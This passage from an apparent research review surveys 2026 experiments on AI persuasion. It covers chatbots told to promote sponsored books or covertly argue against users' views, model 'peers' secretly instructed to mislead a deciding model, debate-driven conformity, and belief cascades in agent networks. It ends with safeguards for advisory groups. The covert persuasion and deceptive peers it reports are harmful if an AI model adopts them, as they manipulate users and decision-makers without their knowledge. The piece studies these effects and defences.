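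In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short general warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and may present one side of an issue.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an online bookshop's catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a title. When an ordinary search page ranked the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of shoppers chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot had instructions to promote them. Another group used the same chatbot but saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels.

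| Experiment | Disclosure | Effect without disclosure | Effect with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label only | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label, aim and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand | General warning, in some cases with the chatbot's position | 8.4 points | 48% smaller |
| Salvi and colleagues | Warning and "Sponsored" labels | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% (difference not significant) |

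A label that only identified the adviser as an AI made no difference, probably because at least 98% of participants already knew that. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, but this kind of label doesn't have to state what the system is trying to achieve.

Stating the motive halved the effect on political opinions. Naming the chatbot's position had no significant effect beyond that of Orchinik and Rand's general warning, perhaps because the position soon becomes obvious in conversation. It is hard to say whether people corrected by the right amount. An adviser that would argue for the same side whatever the facts may still present useful evidence, even though its choice of side is uninformative. The remaining 6.3 points could be a fair response to that evidence or a sign that people are still too trusting. Repeating Liu and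 colleagues' quiz but disclosing the partner's assignment would help to settle this.

The result in the bookshop may be weaker because shoppers had little to lose. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average no worse than the others, and a shopper with no strong preference could sensibly accept the recommendation. People may also resist an argument against their own view more than a suggestion that helps them choose. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

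Warnings could do harm if they make people ignore good advice. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after a warning, but they did not test whether the warning also made accurate arguments less persuasive. In experiments with prediction markets, suspicion led managers to rely too little on prices set by honest traders.

An operator can also tell a model to hide its aim. When Salvi and colleagues did this, the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, but only 14.6% of shoppers noticed any bias. Hidden persuasion had a much smaller effect in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. They instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally.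 After eight weeks, these users' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of these users never encountered it. Even so, this group rated the chatbot slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

These results are reassuring about assistants that people use mainly for other things, but less so about an adviser to a council, because the council raises the subject itself and wants a full answer.

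### What sways a model that listens to other models

In some systems, one model collects the views of several others and makes the final decision. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the deciding role, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model saw the opinions of five peers, some of them secretly told to argue for a wrong answer, on questions about social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools. Most models resisted one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five were misleading. With all five misleading, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

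Following a majority is often sensible. If each of five honest peers is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. The deciding model went wrong because it treated the misleading peers as independent when they were all following the same kind of instruction. An operator that controls several advisers could exploit this mistake by making one opinion look like a majority.

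A single misleading peer had more influence when it wrote a longer argument. When the argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on the social-bias questions fell by three to four percentage points. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten points on the questions where the context made the answer clear. On academic questions, appeals to expertise or logic also misled the larger model more than plain arguments did, but had little extra effect on the smaller one. More capable models are therefore not always harder to mislead, although all six models are well behind today's best.

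The peers in Ko and colleagues' experiment did not discuss the question with one another. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model exchange arguments about 2,400 questions on knowledge, values and safety. As a control, the same model reconsidered each question for the same number of rounds without seeing the other copies' answers. The researchers ran both conditions with Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

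The models often changed their answers before writing any reasoning. When the researchers interrupted Qwen right after it had read the other copies' messages, 65% of the answers it would later change had already changed, compared with 22% in the control. A model's explanation for changing its answer may therefore come after the decision. The reasoning in another copy's message had about twice as much effect on Qwen as the answer alone.

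Batra and colleagues also varied how they described the source of a message. The next table gives their results, converted to odds ratios. A value of 2 means the description doubled the odds of the model choosing the other agent's answer over its own.

| Model | Strong track record instead of a poor one | Professor instead of an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | 1.0 |
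| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.7 | 2.2 |

Giving more weight to a track record than to a title is reasonable, but the models could not check either. An adviser with a stake in the decision could easily claim a strong record. The group should therefore keep the records itself and attach them to each adviser's messages.

Debate made the models agree more without making them much more accurate. Compared with a simple vote on the first answers, it raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by an inconclusive 0.5 for Llama. Compared with the control, it made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common. To measure how much independent judgement remained, the researchers calculated the number of independent voters to which the three agents were equivalent:

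3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The result is 3 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had at first disagreed, it was between 1.02 and 1.07 with debate and between 1.70 and 2.10 without. If three agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they always err together.

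*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations in which some agents, unlike those above, were instructed to persuade. Each simulation connected 18 to 42 copies of the same model in a social network. The four models tested came from OpenAI and Google. For ten rounds, either one agent argued for a policy or two agents argued for opposite sides. After each round, the researchers measured the other agents' opinions from the probabilities each gave to seven answers, ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

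With GPT-4o and a single persuader, 53% of the other agents moved clearly towards the persuader's position and ended up in favour. With two opposed persuaders, average opinions stayed much closer to the model's answers outside the network, though more agents wavered between the two sides. The two persuaders limited each other's influence, as in the theory of competing advisers.

In the contests between two persuaders, agents who saw more of one side's messages tended to move further towards that side. Messages that other agents passed on were less strongly associated with changes of opinion. These are correlations, because the researchers did not assign exposure at random. Only 0.18% of the agents' messages stated a reversal, so anyone reading them would have missed most of the changes. With a single persuader, the number of messages an agent saw barely predicted changes in its opinion.

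### Safeguards for a group

Collecting every member's forecast before discussion helps only if those forecasts count towards the decision. Batra and colleagues' agents all answered independently first and still converged. Judging by their results, a group that votes on the first answers loses only about one percentage point of accuracy. Their agents were honest, so it is an inference that this would help against an adviser with a stake in the decision. Members would also need to forecast before the adviser speaks to any of them.

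The case for using different models also rests mostly on inference. Ko and colleagues found that, on several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B misled other Qwen models more than GPT-4o did, which suggests models are more open to arguments from their own family. But models from different developers can share leanings. In *Belief Cascades*, all four models tended to end up more favourable to climate and economic policies than to statements about culture and social norms. None of these experiments measured whether a mixed group makes better decisions.

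Telling people about an adviser's motive has had mixed results, as described above. Ko and colleagues kept the misleading peers' instructions secret, so they did not test whether disclosure would protect a model. It might, since models do respond to descriptions of a source's track record. Disclosure also depends on an operator who knows the motive and reports it honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

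Messages alone are not enough to trace who influenced whom. *Belief Cascades* recommends also logging which agent saw what, and from whom, and measuring opinions throughout. The simulations tested this as a way to detect influence, not to prevent it. A council could do something similar by asking members for a forecast before and after each adviser speaks.

The council could then score the adviser's influence by how much it improved the average forecast, as a market scoring rule scores a trade, although these studies did not test this. The total score over many decisions would show whether that influence had helped, if the council also learned how rejected projects would have turned out.
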